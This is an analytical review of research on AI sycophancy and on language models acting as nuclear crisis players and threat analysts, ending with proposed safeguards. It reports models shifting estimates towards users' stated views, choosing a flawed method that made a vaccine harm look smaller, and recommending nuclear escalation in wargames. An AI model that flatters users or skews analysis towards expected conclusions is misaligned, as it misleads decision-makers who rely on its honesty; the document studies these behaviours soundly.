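Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, recorded which way people were leaning before they talked to a chatbot and what they decided afterwards. The 1,510 American adults in the study each completed ten tasks from a set of thirty, which included sharing money with a stranger, forecasting a company's earnings and updating a probability after new evidence. For each task, a participant talked to an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one or none. A typical conversation lasted three minutes and opened with a message that stated the participant's leaning. The study was not quite a direct test of selective use, which would keep the quality of the advice the same and vary only whether it agreed with the person receiving it.

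The ordinary chatbot was already somewhat sycophantic, with about 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the user's leaning. Yet it moved decisions away from that leaning, bringing people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

The opposing considerations seem to have influenced participants more than the supporting ones, even though there were fewer of them. The researchers' prediction would probably have been right if participants had accepted only the advice that agreed with them. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the opposing points had more effect because people had often overlooked them. They also think some users may discount a chatbot's agreement, as buyers discount advertisements.

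The more sycophantic chatbot, which had instructions to help people feel confident in their leaning, raised the supporting share to 77%. The moderating effect then almost disappeared, and decisions were about as far apart as with no chatbot. Even this version did not make people more extreme on average, but it kept them from benefiting much from the opposing considerations.

However, after talking to the ordinary chatbot, people were 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations more certain that they had made the best decision. Some of this added certainty was justified, because their errors fell by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. They did not become more convinced that their original leaning was right, so they were mostly more certain of a decision that the conversation had helped to change. The more sycophantic version raised certainty further and reduced errors less, although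 the difference in errors was not always statistically significant. In a crisis, a leader who consulted such a chatbot could feel better informed but be only slightly more accurate.

### When the machine selects the evidence

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, found a much worse effect in a different task. They showed 557 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to guess the rule behind the sequence. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people often guess something narrower, such as "even numbers that go up by 2". After each guess, a chatbot was supposed to give them another sequence that fitted the true rule, and the groups differed in how the chatbot chose it.

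| How the chatbot chose the next sequence | Participants who found the rule |
| --- | --- |
| At random from a list of even-number sequences | 29.5% |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Freely, with instructions to be agreeable | 11.8% |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Freely, with no special instructions | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot did no better than the one that had to fit the participant's guess. It also raised participants' confidence by a similar amount. As a result, many of them became more confident in a wrong rule.

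Batista and Griffiths explain this with Bayes' rule. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 sequences fit the narrow rule and 1,000 fit the broad one, and that a participant thinks the two rules are equally likely. If the next sequence is a random example of the true rule, then 8, 10, 12 is 100 times as likely under the narrow rule, and the participant should become 99% sure of that rule. But the chatbot may have picked 8, 10, 12 because the participant had just proposed the narrow rule. It would then have given the same sequence under either rule, so the participant should stay at 50%.

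A perfectly rational person who did not know how the chatbot chose its examples would make this mistake too. The chatbot has already selected the agreeable evidence, so the person does not have to favour it or dismiss the rest. Batista and Griffiths show that if many such people used the chatbot, each would grow surer of their own belief, but the proportion holding each belief would on average stay the same.

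An analyst could make the same mistake by asking a language model to find reports consistent with preparations for a first strike. The model will probably find ten in a file of several hundred reports, and it would probably find as many in a peaceful month. Treating them as ten new pieces of evidence would be another form of double counting. A random sample of the file would be more informative, though less interesting to read.

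What the chatbots told people helps reconcile the two experiments. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot gave people considerations they had missed, including some against their view, while Batista and Griffiths's ordinary chatbot mostly did not give people the examples that would have shown their mistake. Both experiments suggest that the content of the advice matters more than its tone. In the rule task, the chatbot told to be agreeable did no worse than the ordinary one. In the decision tasks, the share of supporting arguments predicted the effect on people's choices better than flattery did.

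### Studies that found stronger effects

Two other projects have reported that agreeable chatbots entrench beliefs. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. The topics included gun rights and abortion, and participants stated their views and how certain they were before talking to the chatbot, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made their attitudes more extreme and more certain.

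Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied personal disputes in three experiments with 2,405 people. A single exchange with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship, and more convinced that they were right. These disputes are perhaps the closest match to a confrontation between states, since each participant had an opponent whose motives they could judge generously or harshly.

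The comparison groups explain much of the disagreement with Conlon and Schwardmann. They point out that standard models had no effect in the political experiments, and that the shifts came from models explicitly told to agree or disagree. In the first type of experiment on personal disputes, the agreeable model was compared with one told to be critical, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. A gap between the two could arise because the agreeable model does harm or because the critical one does good. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) makes the same distinction and uses a neutral model for comparison.

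The evidence also conflicts on whether people want a model to agree with them. Batista and Griffiths report that participants in both projects rated the sycophantic models as better or less biased. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may like some agreement but notice when there is too much. A leader used to deferential staff might tolerate more, though none of these studies tested that.

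An ordinary chatbot that brings in new information seems more likely to moderate a person's view than to harden it. The risk of reinforcement grows when someone instructs the model to be supportive, or when the user's question makes it search only for supporting evidence. Experiments on people can't settle how far current models shift towards a user's view without such instructions, because that is a question about the models themselves.

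### From volunteers to leaders

Researchers often study decisions about war with college students or people recruited online, because leaders rarely volunteer. The closest substitutes in these experiments were mid-career officers and officials, who advise on such decisions but seldom make them. Using substitutes may not matter much for some biases, such as overconfidence. Friedman gave 775 online participants a survey that one group of officials had taken and found them about as overconfident as the officials. The choice of participants might matter more for other biases, since presenting numbers clearly reduced support for military action online and at one military college but not at the other.

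Horowitz and Kahn defend using members of the general public as participants by noting that fairly junior personnel, not White House officials, would identify aircraft. This is a good defence of their experiment, but it also limits what we can infer from the results about a president reading a warning.

The low stakes in these experiments could bias the results in either direction. Most participants risked a few dollars at most, and the rule task took about five minutes. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people became warier of algorithms as the stakes rose, which would make leaders less deferential than volunteers. But time pressure increases automation bias, and high stakes do not reliably prevent it. In 2003, failures in the automated systems of Patriot air defence missiles and an established habit of relying on their automatic settings contributed to two accidents that killed three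 people. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) include air defence incidents among their case studies in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* and warn that automation bias can lead knowledgeable users to make obvious errors.

The experiments also leave out fear. A participant who leans towards keeping most of three dollars is in a very different position from a leader who thinks a first strike may be coming. That leader might consult the same model every day for weeks, and a small rise in certainty each time could add up. Conlon and Schwardmann found no trend over ten tasks, which is mildly reassuring, but each task was a new problem, so participants never returned to the same worry.

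Leaders also have advisers, and Friedman notes that group discussion can reduce individual biases when members hold different views but amplify them when everyone already agrees. The experimental results are also averages, but a nuclear crisis may depend on one person. An average shift of 0.22 standard deviations towards moderation could include some participants who moved the other way, and a government can't know in advance which way its leader would move.

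A better experiment would measure how officials respond to forecasts, which researchers could do without waiting for a war. Officials could read an intelligence file, estimate the probability of an attack, and then receive a forecast randomly set 20 percentage points above or below their estimate. If they moved equally far towards the higher and lower forecasts, they would be deferring to the model. If frightened officials moved 15 points towards the higher forecasts but only 5 towards the lower ones, they would be using it selectively. Repeating this over several rounds would show how quickly their fear grew.

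## Tests of language models as crisis analysts

A language model could distort a frightened leader's picture of an adversary by predicting escalation no matter who asks, by shifting its estimate towards what the leader seems to believe (sycophancy), or by stating a weak estimate with too much confidence. Most research on language models and nuclear war concerns escalation, and it usually has the models play leaders rather than assess threats. Most measurements of sycophancy use questions unrelated to war.

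### Models as leaders

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put five language models, all now long out of date, in charge of fictional countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in rare cases as far as using nuclear weapons. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), each simulation had eight countries, lasted 14 simulated days and offered 27 possible actions.

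In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more detailed simulation with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, the players led two fictional nuclear powers modelled loosely on the Cold War superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, 21 games in all. Every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne showed the models only descriptions of these actions, but for his analysis he also gave each one a number between −95 and 1,000.

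| Threshold | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | At least one player |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear signalling, such as an alert | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% of games |
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% | 95% of games |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% | 76% of games |

Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose something slightly less drastic, but the game escalated it under a rule that imitated accidents by sometimes making a nuclear action more extreme than the player intended.

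No model picked any of the eight options for making concessions. This is less surprising given the scoring, in which the player who took the more forceful action gained territory and a large enough lead won the game. Conceding therefore usually brought a player closer to losing.

### Signalling or use?

Press accounts disagree about what happened in 95% of the simulated crises. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) reports nuclear threats in 95% of them. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* first says that models launched nuclear strikes in 95%, then gives the same figure for nuclear signalling.

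Payne's paper reports on 21 games. At least one side engaged in nuclear signalling in every game, and both sides did in 20 games (95%). Tactical nuclear use also occurred in 20 games (95%).

The figure for nuclear use may be slightly too high. Payne counted any action numbered 450 or above as crossing the tactical threshold, but two of the actions above 450 are only threats to destroy cities. The accident rule could also turn a threat into a strike that the model had not chosen.

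Counting by game also makes nuclear use look more routine than it was. Payne lists 28 choices at or above the tactical threshold before the last turn of a game. Even if both players had made another such choice on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of roughly 650 choices, or 11%. That would still be a high rate of nuclear use, but most choices stopped well short of it.

### The effect of a deadline

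Nine of the games had no deadline beyond a 40-turn limit, and twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Against the other models, it won none of four games without a deadline and six of eight with one, while Claude won all six without a deadline and two of six with one.

Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. The games without deadlines concerned alliances and rising powers, while in two of the four deadline scenarios the players' state or regime faced destruction. But GPT-5.2 also escalated sharply in the other two, a race for minerals and a standoff over territory. Payne also notes that the model had backed down in earlier rounds of the most frightening scenario, when nothing enforced the deadline. The deadline therefore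 probably had some effect of its own, though GPT-5.2 played only two games in each of these scenarios.

This could matter for strategic warning because a warning often contains a deadline. If a leader asks a model how to respond to an attack expected within 96 hours, the model might give more aggressive advice than it would if given the same indicators without the date.

### Tests that found more restraint

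League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected their AI players to escalate too. They gave two nuclear-armed states a border dispute and let the players set their own goals. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use began only when League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times. Their players could also propose any move, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, so the stated goal may not fully explain why the results differed from Payne's.

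The largest test so far is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models recommended a course of action for the state involved. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its escalation responses, but nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reports a test in which nine models advised a nuclear-armed state on the last move of a game. The opponent could not retaliate, and the models were told that the leadership expected to win. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch every time in English. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended one in 90% of runs when its side was losing, but never when its side was level or ahead. Recommendations also varied by language. When its side was winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs in English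 and none in Japanese.

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, so it shows how much the results depend on the task.

| Test | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it chose nuclear use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state for up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a state for up to 12 to 20 turns | 100% of games |
| Touchent, in English | Choose one move against a defenceless opponent | 100% of runs |
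| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five courses of action | Under 2% of responses |

The results are in different units, since a model has many chances to use a weapon in one game. Even so, calling GPT-5.2 a hawk or a dove on this evidence would be misleading, because instructions to win, deadlines and scoring rules seem to affect its behavior a great deal.

Training data may also matter. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, share Johnson's concern that the training texts contain more about escalation than about backing down. They add that governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, but express their doubts in private, so those doubts are missing from the training texts. This explanation is plausible but hard for anyone outside the AI companies to test. It must also be consistent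 with the restraint that some models showed after training on much of the same literature.

### A player is not an analyst

Choosing actions to reach a goal in a crisis game is a different task from estimating what someone else will do, which is an analyst's job. A model might launch a strike because the game's rules reward it, even after correctly estimating that its opponent had no plans to attack. Panda and Reddie similarly argue that games between models provide data about models but little evidence of how human leaders behave in a crisis.

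A model's moves in a game show how it would assess a threat only if they depend on what it expects its opponent to do, and not just on its goal or the scoring. Its forecasts would also have to err in the same direction as its moves, and that error would have to persist when the model has no side to play and is reading reports about a real state.

Payne's data allow a partial check of whether aggressive models also expect too much aggression from others, because each model forecast its opponent's action every turn. Only Gemini fit that pattern, overestimating its opponents by an average of 55 points on the action scale. Claude made strategic nuclear threats in more games than the others, but it overestimated its opponents by only 6 points on average. GPT-5.2 underestimated them by 43.

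These averages are rough, partly because the scale is uneven. Withdrawing all forces and launching a full conventional assault are 80 points apart, while a single step near the top of the scale can be 125 points. The models also faced different mixtures of opponents. But the forecasts resemble strategic warning more closely than the moves do, and they don't show a general tendency to exaggerate the threat.

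Some of the worst forecasts underestimated the opponent. GPT-5.2's forecasts were too low by at least 200 points 11% of the time, compared with 8% for Gemini and 6% for Claude. Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 assumed its opponents shared its own preference for restraint. In two games with deadlines, Gemini predicted from GPT-5.2's past restraint that it would not use nuclear weapons, just before GPT-5.2 launched a devastating attack. An analyst that made either assumption would give a leader false reassurance.

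One of Payne's scenarios resembles a prompt from a fearful user, telling both players that the opponent was preparing a massive first strike and that the side that hesitated would be annihilated. In its game against Gemini, Claude noted that its intelligence was only moderately reliable and began by pulling its forces back. In a game against GPT-5.2, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn, partly because it reasoned that the chance to strike first was disappearing. GPT-5.2 had announced a final nuclear warning three turns in a row, so Gemini was not reacting to the prompt alone. Two games prove very little about either model, but they show that an alarming prompt does not always produce an escalatory response.

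*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* describes how several models assessed a real crisis as it stood on 27 February 2026, shortly before the United States attacked Iran. In their assessments, the situation had gone beyond threats and was moving towards open conflict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 relied heavily on the size of the American deployment, and the models differed on how much weight to give the talks still going on in Geneva. They were right about the danger, but one case in which war did break out cannot show how often they would raise a false alarm.

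### Following the user

A leader's opinion is sometimes evidence. A defence minister who says that an attack is coming may have seen a report that the model has not. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) therefore treats sycophancy about facts as a matter of degree, based on how much further a model moves towards the user's belief than that belief justifies as evidence. If the minister has seen only the reports that the model already has, any shift towards the minister's view counts the same evidence twice.

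Batista and Griffiths cite a 2025 study in which users stated a wrong answer as their belief. Models from seven families agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. Those questions had correct answers, and a model has much more room to agree without making an obvious mistake when the question is about an adversary's intentions.

Phrases such as "I'm sure" and "I think" can also change a model's answer significantly, according to *SWAY* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments. One of those experiments found that users were most likely to change a model's answer when their objection cited a source. Frightened officials might easily sound certain and cite a report that the model's answer already reflects.

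*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate sycophancy from reasonable updating by asking models for a probability in three versions of the same question. The first version contains no opinion, the second says that an unnamed person expects a certain outcome, and the third says that the user expects it. In an invented example, a model might answer 40%, 48% and 60%. The 8-point rise between the first two answers could be a reasonable response to someone's opinion. The further 12-point rise depends only on whose opinion it is, so it measures sycophancy.

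Atwell and colleagues found such shifts in several models, on questions about how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral and whether a culture would accept it. The conversations included negotiations, perhaps the type closest to a crisis between states. Sycophancy usually increased error in models that overreacted to evidence. In models that underreacted, it could bring the estimate closer to the right answer by accident. In a crisis, a fearful user might likewise push such a model towards a correct warning, but would have no way of knowing that their own influence had produced it.

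### The model's own assumptions

A model can also bring assumptions that the user never stated. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave four AI agents identical data about a possible invasion and asked whether the attacker had more than a 50% chance of decisive success. The data combined past cases, expert assessments and simulations, and Yang constructed them so that the true probability was 58%. Only the names changed between versions, with China attacking Taiwan in one, Turkey attacking Cyprus in another, and no real names in a third.

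When asked separately beforehand, the agents had rated an attack on Cyprus as more likely to succeed than one on Taiwan. They then tended to give the Turkish attack a higher probability of success, although the numbers in both cases were the same. The exception was GPT-5.6 Sol, whose yes-or-no conclusions on this task stayed largely the same whichever countries were named.

It is reasonable for a model to use background knowledge about Taiwan and Cyprus, but a user who asks what a set of data shows may get the model's existing opinion mixed in with the answer. In a medical version of the experiment, the agents' opinions also influenced how they did the analysis. When the data were said to be about a vaccine, Claude Opus 4.8 preferred a flawed method that made a harmful effect look smaller in 66% of runs, compared with 6% when they were said to be about alcohol. If an agent treated reports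 about a distrusted state in the same way, a leader relying on it would see a careful-looking calculation and might not notice the choice of method.

The nuclear benchmark suggests similar associations with countries. On average, the eight models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that this gap may partly reflect real differences in doctrine. The recommendations alone cannot show whether it comes from accurate information about North Korea or from prejudice.

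### How sure the models are

There is less evidence on whether models are overconfident about threats. Good forecasting scores on general world events suggest that the best systems are not wildly overconfident on ordinary questions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that capable models' stated probabilities are highly informative about their later decisions and about outcomes, and that changing how the instructions framed a decision had little effect on the strongest models.

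A model's probabilities can be informative without being calibrated. Suppose a model assigns a 90% chance of attack to each crisis in one group and a 50% chance to each in another, and attacks follow in 20% and 2% of them, respectively. The ranking is correct, so it would be useful for deciding which crisis to examine first, but a leader who took the 90% literally would overestimate the danger by 70 percentage points. Testing calibration requires many intelligence questions with known answers, and no published study appears to have compared models' stated confidence with their accuracy on such a set.

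Repeating a question is an easier way to spot unstable advice. Jensen and colleagues put every prompt to each model five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who asks only once gets a fluent answer and does not see this variation. A consistent model is not necessarily cautious, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

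### The missing test

The most direct test would be to give a model the same file of indicators each time and change only the user's attitude. The file might contain twenty reports about an invented adversary, so that the model's training data would include neither the outcome nor opinions about the country. A fearful user would write that an attack is clearly coming, a sceptical user would write that this looks like another exercise, and a neutral user would give no view. All three would then ask for the probability of an attack within 30 days.

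Suppose the neutral prompt produces an estimate of 20%, the fearful one 33% and the sceptical one 11%. In odds, these are 1 to 4, 1 to 2 and 1 to 8. The user's attitude has doubled or halved the odds, as a separate piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 or 1/2 would. A fearful adviser and a sceptical one could each consult the model about the same file and conclude that its estimate supported their view.

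If the researchers generated the files from a process with known probabilities, as Yang did, the same experiment could separate the three problems. Answers to the neutral prompts that were too high on average would show a lean towards alarm. A gap between answers to the fearful and sceptical prompts would show sycophancy, especially if it was larger than when an unnamed colleague held the same views. Researchers could test calibration by comparing the stated probabilities with how often attacks followed across many files.

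Nobody appears to have published this exact test, but several studies have run parts of it. The closest on foreign policy, apart from Yang's, is *Poli-Bias* (2026), which checks whether a model's analysis of a conflict becomes more favourable to a country when the user claims to come from there. Jensen and colleagues came close to a fearful prompt when they added one sentence saying that the crisis endangered the state's survival and then another raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of nuclear threats and strikes rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but did not change significantly for the other five models.

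| Study | What changed | What the model produced | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atwell and colleagues | Whether anyone held an opinion, and who | A probability | Indicators of an attack |
| Yang | The countries named | A probability and a yes-or-no conclusion | A user with a view |
| Jensen and colleagues | Sentences about survival and a nuclear strike | A recommended action | An estimate of the threat |
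| *Poli-Bias* | The user's nationality | An analysis of a conflict | A fearful or sceptical user |

These results make it likely that models' answers would shift to some degree towards a fearful user's view, but the size of the shift could differ greatly between models and might be close to zero for the steadiest ones. Measuring it with 100 files, three prompts and 20 repetitions would take 6,000 responses per model, a modest number given that Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 from eight models.

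## Safeguards and the evidence that they work

If a model drifts towards its users' fears, a government can limit the harm by changing how people use it. Most proposed safeguards address the belief loop, and a few address the collection and action loops. Researchers have tested some of these safeguards, mostly on tasks very unlike those in a nuclear crisis.

### Several readings, each with a cost

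The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed the American estimates of 1984 and thought the analysts had defended one strong conclusion by explaining away the facts that did not fit. It proposed that, on the gravest questions, analysts set out every major interpretation in full and weigh each one by the rough probability that it was correct and by the risk to the United States of wrongly rejecting it.

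The Board suggested three readings of Soviet behaviour. The first was that Soviet leaders had not changed their strategic thinking and were using propaganda and deception to slow the American arms build-up. The second was that Kremlin factions were exaggerating the American threat to win a power struggle and excuse a poor economy. The third was that the leaders really believed the United States was seeking superiority, possibly to strike first. The figures in the table are invented, because the Board gave none.

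| Reading | Probability | Cost of wrongly rejecting it | Probability × cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Propaganda | 60% | 10 | 6 |
| Power struggle | 30% | 5 | 1.5 |
| Genuine fear | 10% | 500 | 50 |

An analyst who had to pick one reading would report propaganda. But genuine fear has more than eight times the expected loss, and its expected loss would still be larger if its probability were only 2%. A president could still believe that the Soviets were probably bluffing and order a less alarming exercise next year. If that precaution meant a loss of 5 but halved the danger from genuine fear, it would reduce the expected loss by 25.

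The same arithmetic can reinforce a fear. Suppose a Soviet analyst thinks there is a 95% chance that the United States is only deterring and a 5% chance that it is preparing to attack. If the analyst assigns a loss of 500 to dismissing a real attack and 10 to a needless alert, the expected loss is 25 without an alert and 9.5 with one, so the analyst recommends an alert. But an alert may frighten the Americans into one of their own. If the analyst accounts for this by raising the loss from a needless alert to 30, its expected loss becomes 28.5, and staying calm is better. If the table leaves out what a mistaken precaution could set off, the analyst will end up acting on a sufficiently terrible possibility at almost any probability.

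The Board derived its method in hindsight from one episode and did not test it. It also doubted that any simple reorganisation would make analysts write this way, and thought policymakers would have to insist on it.

Trials of a related technique, the "analysis of competing hypotheses", are discouraging. An analyst using it lists the possible explanations, marks how well each piece of evidence fits each one, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the technique or not. Those who had learned it skipped some steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and accurate.

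Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, found that analysts who used no set method were slightly more accurate than those who used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The average error fell by 61% when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts.

These results suggest that filling in a grid does not by itself produce good probabilities. They do not refute the Board's method, because the technique leaves out the consequences of being wrong. Averaging analysts' estimates is easy and looks more promising. It works by cancelling out errors that differ, so it would help less if all the analysts had read the same model's draft first.

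### Tracing shared evidence

Leaders need to know which reports and assumptions a model shares with the analysts who brief them, so that they don't count the same evidence twice. Shanahan wants American officials to require disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options. He points out that output written for another purpose can end up in nuclear planning without attribution, and that a crisis may leave no time to ask where it came from.

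Disclosing that a warning is "AI-assisted" is a start, but it would take a list of sources to show a leader that the model was given the same forty reports as the analysts. Staff could also rerun the model without the reports the leader has already seen, whereas a human analyst cannot erase those reports from memory.

If the reports new to the leader double the model's odds on their own, and are independent of the earlier reports, they should double the leader's odds too. The check is less complete for a language model, because staff cannot remove what the model learned in training. The check also does not expose a bad base rate that everyone shares. The case for it rests on arithmetic, which does not establish whether officials under pressure would read the list.

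### Judging before looking

Another safeguard is to have people write down their own estimate before they see the model's. This stops the model's number from becoming the starting point for their thinking, and it leaves a record of how much they changed their estimate after seeing it.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested a version of this in *To Trust or to Think*, with 199 people choosing ingredients to make meals lower in carbohydrates. An AI made suggestions, some of them wrong. Some participants had to decide before seeing the suggestion, while others had to wait or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on bad advice more than adding explanations did, but they did not eliminate it. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so a leader who can choose how to receive forecasts may well switch such a safeguard off.

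Making a judgment before seeing advice does not prevent deference. Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study also answered before they saw any advice, yet many changed their answers. A written estimate might even make selective use of advice worse by giving a leader a position to defend.

Staff could check whether a leader gives more weight to alarming forecasts than to reassuring ones by asking the leader to write down in advance how much each possible forecast would change their estimate of the risk. Suppose a leader who puts the risk at 40% would move up to 55% if the model returned 60%, but down only to 38% if it returned 20%. Staff would see this imbalance before anyone had seen the forecast, when it is easier to discuss.

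### Asking for rival explanations

A model can argue for several interpretations of the evidence as easily as for one, so staff could ask for the best case for each, at equal length. Leaving the leader's own view out of the prompt would remove one cause of sycophancy. Whenever the adversary moves its forces, one of the interpretations should be that it is reacting to an alert on the leader's own side. Including this explanation would directly target the action loop.

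The most relevant evidence is Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that an ordinary chatbot moderated people's decisions by raising considerations they had overlooked. In Johnson's Taiwan and Kashmir stories, however, superiors dismiss the innocent explanations that officers offer. Johnson accepts that alternative scenarios could reduce overconfidence but warns that too many could overload users and make them overly cautious.

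Weak innocent explanations may be worse than none, because a leader can reject them all and conclude that the fear has survived a test. Evaluators could check for weak explanations by giving the model files from past exercises that turned out to be harmless and seeing whether specialists rate its innocent explanations as highly as its alarming ones.

### Training, checklists and pauses

Short training can improve probability estimates. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested a module of less than an hour in geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence. Over four years, it improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with no training. This is good evidence for training analysts but weaker evidence about leaders, who may not attend and who rarely get the regular feedback that tournament forecasters do.

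Johnson recommends techniques that force people to slow down, such as the "diagnostic timeout" doctors take to review their reasoning and the checklist pilots work through before take-off. He also wants officers to learn about automation bias and the limits of generative AI. Finally, he proposes wargames that pit people and models against each other in different combinations, so researchers can try out safeguards before a real crisis.

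The evidence for checklists in medicine is mixed. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) reported that the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after eight hospitals introduced a checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) found no significant reduction in deaths after 101 hospitals did the same. Neither study was a randomised trial. One possible explanation for the difference is that staff can tick the boxes without changing what they do, and a minister could do the same with a checklist.

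Strategic warning usually leaves time for a pause, but the pause helps only if people use it to learn something new. If they spend it asking the model the same question again, they may become more certain without any new evidence.

*Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop that came close to testing warnings about bias. The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, had groups of analysts, former military advisers and technologists work through the same simulated nuclear crisis three times. The first round used ordinary intelligence and diplomacy. The second added deepfakes, AI-generated misinformation and cyber disruption. The third kept these and added AI-based warnings. Before each group discussed its decision, the warnings flagged points where a bias might enter.

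The participants compared the rounds afterwards, but Pogrebna and Paul report no measured effect of the warnings. An effect would have been hard to interpret anyway, because every group received the warnings on its third attempt at the same crisis and any improvement could have come from practice. Giving the warnings to a random half of the groups would solve that problem.

Participants' reflections at the workshop fit the idea of selective use. Groups took the AI's output as confirmation when it matched their expectations, and were more likely to set it aside than to look into it when it did not. Participants also worried that reassuring forecasts could also be dangerous, because a low predicted chance of conflict could tempt leaders to take bigger risks. Some of these remarks were about how real leaders might behave, so they are informed opinion more than observation.

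Two of the seven biases that the participants identified contribute to the action loop. People assume that an adversary's friendly gestures are deceptive, and they see their own precautions as defensive but the same precautions as aggressive when an adversary takes them. A general warning may do little to counter these biases. A checklist question with a factual answer, such as "Which of the adversary's movements came after our own alert?", seems more likely to help.

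### Maps instead of predictions

Some of these problems would be smaller if models didn't give leaders forecasts. In his article for RUSI, Leo Keay argues that models should map the routes a crisis could take, with the costs and risks of each, and shouldn't be judged on whether they can predict who will use nuclear weapons. He says that refusing to use models would leave leaders relying on a handful of historical crises and a few wargames.

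Keay has built simulations of this kind, including a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a larger war in 2035 between the United States, China and Russia. He gives a language model material on doctrine, history and earlier wargames, requires it to weigh escalation against restraint, and runs the simulation hundreds of times under different conditions. A side tended to use nuclear weapons first when it was about to lose the conventional war in the region, before its survival as a state was in question. Nuclear use usually stayed limited, and decisive victories were rare.

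Keay reached similar conclusions in tabletop exercises with people and treats the agreement as corroboration of his simulations. But he also used insights from human exercises to build the simulations. If those insights came from the same exercises, or from others built on the same ideas, he is counting some of the evidence twice.

Johnson's objection goes further, because he thinks that a path a model generates often and vividly will come to seem likely, even if its makers insist that it is only an exploration. An experiment in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* supports him. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked some professional forecasters for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year, and asked others for the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The second event is a special case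 of the first, so it cannot be more probable, but the average estimate for it was more than three times as high because the added detail made the story easier to believe.

Repeated simulations meant to map possible outcomes become a forecast again once someone counts the results. If 300 of 500 runs end in nuclear use, a briefing will probably include "60%", although that figure describes the model and its instructions and may have little to do with the actual risk.

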